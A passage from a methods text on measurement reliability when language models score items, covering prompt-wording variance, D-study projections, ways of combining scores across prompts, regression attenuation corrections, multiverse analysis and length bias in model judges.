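People also answer differently when a question or scale changes. Camuffo and colleagues cite survey research from the 1980s in which small changes of phrasing altered the answers even though the intended meaning was the same. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others that compared a scale from 0 to 10 with one from −5 to +5. The end labels were the same on both scales, but people chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers. They took a negative score to mean that the opposite quality was present, and a low positive score to mean only that the quality was absent. In 2007, Tourangeau and others found a similar shift towards the positive end when they replaced a scale from 1 to 7 with one from −3 to +3.

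The models' toxicity scores moved in the same direction, towards the upper half of signed scales. The models may have learned this way of reading negative numbers from human-written text, although Jo and colleagues' experiment can't confirm that.

None of the decompositions in the first table gave human raters the same set of wordings as the models, so they can't show whether people or models are more sensitive to wording. A fair comparison would be difficult because a model can score the same essay under two prompts with no memory of its first answer, while a person who has just given an essay 62 will remember it. Researchers therefore usually give different wordings to different groups of people. Comparing the groups' averages reveals any overall shift in scores, but measuring the item-by-prompt interaction requires several people in each group to rate every item.

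Human scores used as a benchmark also usually come from a single set of instructions. If a new prompt lowers a model's agreement with those scores, the prompt may be worse, or it may be less like the instructions the human raters received.

Human panels have one advantage over repeated calls to the same model, because ten people who read the same instruction will probably interpret it in slightly different ways. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of any one interpretation. Ten calls with the same prompt are likely to share an interpretation, so averaging them removes little more than run-to-run noise.

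## How many wordings to use and how to combine them

Averaging over different wordings and models reduces errors that repeated calls with one prompt do not. Once researchers have estimated the variance components, they can use generalizability theory to predict how much adding prompts, models or runs would help. This step is called a *D-study* (decision study).

### Projecting the gain from more calls

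In a D-study, the researcher divides each error component by the number of conditions the average covers. With p prompts, m models and r runs, the error variance that affects the order of the items is

(item × prompt) / p + (item × model) / m + (item × prompt × model) / (p × m) + run / (p × m × r)

In Kishore's simulated data, these four components are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. With two prompts, two models and one run, the error variance is 0.026 + 0.077 + 0.018 + 0.027 = 0.148. The item component is 1.089, so the generalizability coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.148), or 0.88. The dependability coefficient also counts the prompt, model and prompt × model components as error, after dividing them in the same way.

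| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per item | Generalizability (order) | Dependability (level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Running one prompt five times takes more calls than running four prompts once each, and gains less than half as much. Even an unlimited number of runs of one prompt would only reach 0.80, because the interactions would remain. Unlimited prompts with a single model would reach 0.88, which two prompts on each of two models achieve in four calls.

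A call with a new prompt is also a new run, so it averages out run-to-run noise just as well as a repeat does, and it also averages out the item-by-prompt interaction. For a fixed number of calls, repeating a prompt therefore never gives more reliable scores than adding equivalent prompts. The difference is small when the interaction is tiny, and five runs of one prompt can then be more reliable than single runs of four prompts because they include one more call.

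Whether to add prompts or models depends on the data. If the item × prompt and item × model components in Kishore's simulation swapped values, four prompts with one model would give 0.89, and one prompt with three models would give only 0.82.

For a study with one model and one run per prompt, a shortcut is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Li and Ni (2026) use in *Measured or Real?*. If a single prompt has reliability r, the average over k prompts has reliability k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Reaching 0.9 takes two prompts if r is 0.84, as in the invented table, and six if r is 0.61, the average correlation between Espinal Maya's four framings. In Li and Ni's measurements of how hard multiple-choice questions were for language models, a single combination of wording and answer order had a reliability of at most 0.65, so reaching 0.9 would take at least five combinations.

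### Confidence intervals and budgets

A confidence interval that ignores the prompt component becomes less reliable as items are added. With one prompt and the variance components from the invented example, a 95% interval based only on the spread of item scores would contain the average over all acceptable prompts about 80% of the time with 10 items, 40% with 100 and 14% with 1,000.

Messing found the same pattern in 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches that three judges scored with five prompts each. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% by 2,000 matches. Intervals that accounted for variation across prompts and judges kept coverage at or above 95%. They were sometimes wider than necessary because they also accounted for judges and prompts outside the test.

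Intervals based only on reruns can be narrower still. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, the published intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the choice of software that gives each model its instructions and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

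Messing also compared ways of spending a budget. In the MMLU rows, the models are answering test questions and there is no judge.

| Test | Starting design | Alternative | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 141 answers, 1 prompt, 1 judge | Fewer answers, more judges | Same | Projected standard error 9% lower |
| AILuminate | 141 answers, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 3 prompts, 3 judges | 9 times | Projected standard error 49% lower |
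| MMLU | 1 prompt, 3 runs per question | More questions, then more prompts | Same | Starting design's error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large |
| MMLU | 1 prompt, 1 run, as many questions as possible | More questions, then more prompts | Same, at larger budgets | Error about half |
| Chatbot Arena | 1 prompt, 1 judge | 5 prompts, 3 judges | 15 times | Agreement with human votes 72.5%, up from 67.0% |

On AILuminate, increasing to five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the starting design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. The halving on MMLU appears only once all 200 available questions have been used and the remaining calls can go to new prompts. The Arena gain applies to scores from 1 to 5. When the judges picked a winner directly, averaging raised agreement by only 1.3 points.

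The best use of extra calls differed between these tests, so Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the prompts, judges and items a study might use. The MMLU pilot needed only 30 questions.

### How many wordings it takes to measure the prompt component

A few prompts may be enough to stabilize the scores but far too few to estimate how much prompts differ. The table shows how the estimate of the prompt variance component becomes more precise as prompts are added, assuming that prompt effects are normally distributed and that there are enough items to make the residual negligible.

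| Prompts | Standard deviation of the estimate, relative to the true value | 95% interval, as multiples of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.27 to 39 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.32 to 14 |
| 6 | 63% | 0.39 to 6.0 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.58 to 2.1 |

Zhu's simulated design, with 210 answers and three paraphrases of the scoring instruction, fits the first row. In the middle 90% of simulated studies, the estimated dependability of a single wording ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Two teams using the same judge and method could therefore disagree, with one concluding that wording hardly matters and the other that the judge is unfit for use with pass marks.

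Kishore, whose four prompts gave a similarly wide interval, recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. Even with ten, the upper limit of the interval is about three times the estimated prompt variance. That is precise enough to tell a negligible prompt variance from a large one, but not to compare two studies closely.

The item-by-prompt interaction is easier to estimate because every item contributes information about it. With the same four prompts, Kishore's interval for it ran only from 0.041 to 0.068. Researchers who need only a ranking can therefore use fewer wordings, if no single wording behaves very differently from the rest.

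One unusual condition can account for most of the variance attributed to a factor, as the MMLU prompt that Messing excluded would have done. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 chatbot answers about brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in sentiment scores with English included and 5.1% without it. It is therefore worth repeating an analysis of prompts with each prompt left out in turn.

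A large study could score all its items with three or four prompts and use ten or more on only a random sample of 200 items. In a study of 18,796 task statements, running ten prompts on 200 of them would add at most 2,000 calls.

### Averaging, standardising, ranking or calibrating

After re-keying any inverted scores, a researcher still has to decide how to combine the columns.

| Method | Differences between prompts that it removes | What it loses |
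|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | None, but they partly cancel | Equal influence for each prompt |
| Standardise within each prompt, then average | Shift and even stretch | The level and units of the scores |
| Average the ranks | Shift and any stretch that keeps the order | The level and the size of the gaps |
| Calibrate to human labels | Shift and stretch relative to the human scores | Labelling time, and some of the spread |

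None of these methods removes reordering. Averaging only reduces it, because different prompts favour different items.

Averaging raw scores gives more influence to prompts that spread the items further apart. In the invented example, X leads W by 20 points under prompt 1 and trails by 10 under prompt 3, so X is ahead by 5 on average. If prompt 1's scores were half as spread out, X's lead there would be 10 and the two would tie on average, even though each prompt would still rank the items in the same order. Raw averages keep the original scale, but their level depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

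If the researcher standardises each prompt's scores before averaging, X stays ahead of W with or without the compression. But pass marks lose their meaning, and if two studies standardise separately, both will average zero even if one has much better essays. Standardising also magnifies the differences between scores from a prompt that barely separates the items. In the typical run from the study of research articles, where nearly every article got a 3, a difference of one point could become more than four standard deviations.

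Converting scores to ranks also handles uneven compression, but a one-point gap between adjacent items then counts as much as a 50-point gap. Adding an item can change the ranks of the others, and short scales produce many ties. For short scales, the textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes an alternative based on the graded response model mentioned earlier. With this method, a judge's tendency to avoid 5s doesn't count against the items, but the model is harder to fit and explain than an average.

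To *calibrate* scores, a researcher has people rate a sample of the items, finds the line or curve that best predicts their ratings from the judge's scores, and applies it to the judge's scores for all the items. This is the natural choice for pass marks, because it puts the scores on the human raters' scale. The calibration may not hold for a new prompt or model version. Unless the judge predicts the human ratings perfectly, the calibrated scores are also less spread out than the human ones, so too few items will reach a very high pass mark.

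#### Settings that should stay separate

Averaging over prompts can hide differences that are results in their own right. Li and Ni tested models on school science questions with no worked examples in the prompt and with two. Llama 3.2 3B led Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points with two. The average puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four tests, and comparing averages gave a single winner in 15 of them.

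They recommend averaging over conditions that readers would consider interchangeable and reporting separately any condition that the result names, as in "two-shot accuracy". When in doubt, they keep the conditions separate, since this loses only some statistical power. By that rule, scores for how much AI helps with a task belong in a separate column from scores for how it changes the value of the work. The reversal may also reveal a fault in the test, since Llama's drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented the two examples as earlier turns of a chat.

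### Scores in a regression

Noise in a score weakens its estimated effect on something else, such as wages. In a regression with one predictor, Espinal Maya notes, the estimate shrinks on average to

true effect × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

This weakening is called *attenuation*. With a single call to one model, Kishore's components give a ratio of 0.74, so a true effect of 1 would appear as 0.74.

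A second score for the same items can correct this. Economists use it as an *instrument*, dividing its covariance with wages by its covariance with the first score. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the covariance between the scores contains only true variance and the estimate is right on average. If the scores share errors, the correction is incomplete. The table applies this method to Kishore's components, assuming that the item component is what affects the outcome.

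| Source of the second score | Errors shared with the first | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No second score | – | 74% |
| Another run | All three interactions that involve items | 80% |
| Another prompt, same model | Item × model | 88% |
| Another model, same prompt | Item × prompt | 95% |
| Another prompt and another model | None | 100% |

Giving one model two framings corrects only part of the attenuation here, because the model makes some of the same errors under both. If those errors are also related to wages, for example because the model overrates the tasks of prestigious jobs, the estimate can be too high or too low.

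When Espinal Maya used Claude Sonnet 4's scores as an instrument for Claude Haiku 4.5's, the coefficient of the index in a wage equation rose from 0.080 to 0.100. Dividing 0.080 by the estimated ratio of 0.88 gives 0.091, which explains only about half of the rise. Espinal Maya also states that the correction agrees with estimates from an outside instrument, but for the extra value of these skills where firms use more AI, the coefficient was 0.041 with the correction and 0.234 with the outside instrument.

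The paper recommends choosing the second model from the same family, because Haiku agreed better with Sonnet (a rank correlation of 0.75) than with GPT-4o mini (0.43). This advice seems risky. Models from one developer may agree because they make the same mistakes, and the method fails when models share mistakes.

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, create the measures from separate random parts of the data instead. In their reanalysis of a study of gendered language in German parliamentary speeches, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%. Their method also requires independent errors, and it targets the model's average measurement, so it doesn't correct an error the model makes throughout the data. They acknowledge that methods using human labels are more efficient where such labels exist.

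Researchers can also correct a correlation directly, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This can fail badly when a reliability is close to zero. When Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify, it gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of 100 groups of images. They correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then use the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals in place of the estimates. Another option is SIMEX, which *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) applies to judge scores of interview answers. The researcher adds extra noise to the scores, sees how much the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. After this correction, some of the paper's smaller effects lost statistical significance, but its main result held.

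All these corrections assume that the errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example with scores as the outcome. If a model is half a point too generous to one group and half a point too harsh to an equally large one, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is a full point too large. This error is separate from attenuation, and averaging over prompts that share it won't remove it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that each model has its own pattern of errors, so the bias depends on which model is used.

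### Wrong conclusions, and the case for reporting every prompt

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

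Labels from even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses that had none in the human labels. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%. The 31% gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

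These figures need some care because the human labels are also only a sample, and a result can count as wrong when it falls just on the other side of the significance threshold. Error rates were highest near that threshold, at close to 70%. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026, although Baumann and colleagues found diminishing returns from larger models, and on some tasks accurate labels still led to wrong conclusions.

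A researcher looking for a particular result could usually find it by trying different models and prompts. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and 68% of the real differences could be reversed. Some false positives would be likely with 90 or more combinations per task, but using only the seven best models still produced them for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Because these searches varied both models and prompts, they don't show the effect of rewording alone.

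Two statistical corrections that combine human labels with model labels, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, greatly reduced false positives but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that included model labels.

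Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them, which is called *multiverse analysis*. This complements averaging, because the average gives a steadier estimate and the full set of results shows whether the conclusion depends on one prompt. The method works only if the researcher fixes the list before seeing the results. The share of prompts that support a conclusion isn't the probability that it is true, since ten near-copies of one prompt would count ten times.

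Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, tested 600 specifications for using language models to answer surveys in place of people. The difference between supporters of the two American parties had the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on a third. But on the questions they considered well posed, the difference was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real respondents.

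### Agreement between prompts is not validity

The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that judges can agree because they share a bias. Their scores are then reliable but wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale that is always two kilos too high.

Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated models, but their scores still passed the usual checks. The average score over four prompts and three models had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. Its mean was almost identical to the human mean, and it agreed with individual human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another. Going from one call to sixty would raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.94 but would not reduce the extra credit for length.

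Kishore found the bias by subtracting the human scores from the models' scores and testing whether the difference grew with length. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the models' scores. Polite requests often take more words, so the models' correlation alone would not have proved a bias. The test also requires both sets of scores to be similarly spread out. If the models' scores are more spread out, the difference will grow with anything related to quality. Kishore suggests including the human average in the regression to guard against this.

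Possible remedies are to tell the judge to ignore length, calibrate its scores against human ratings, or control for length in the later analysis. Calibration has to include length as well as the judge's score. Otherwise, a long request and a short one that the judge scored equally will still have equal scores after calibration, even if people would have rated the short one higher.
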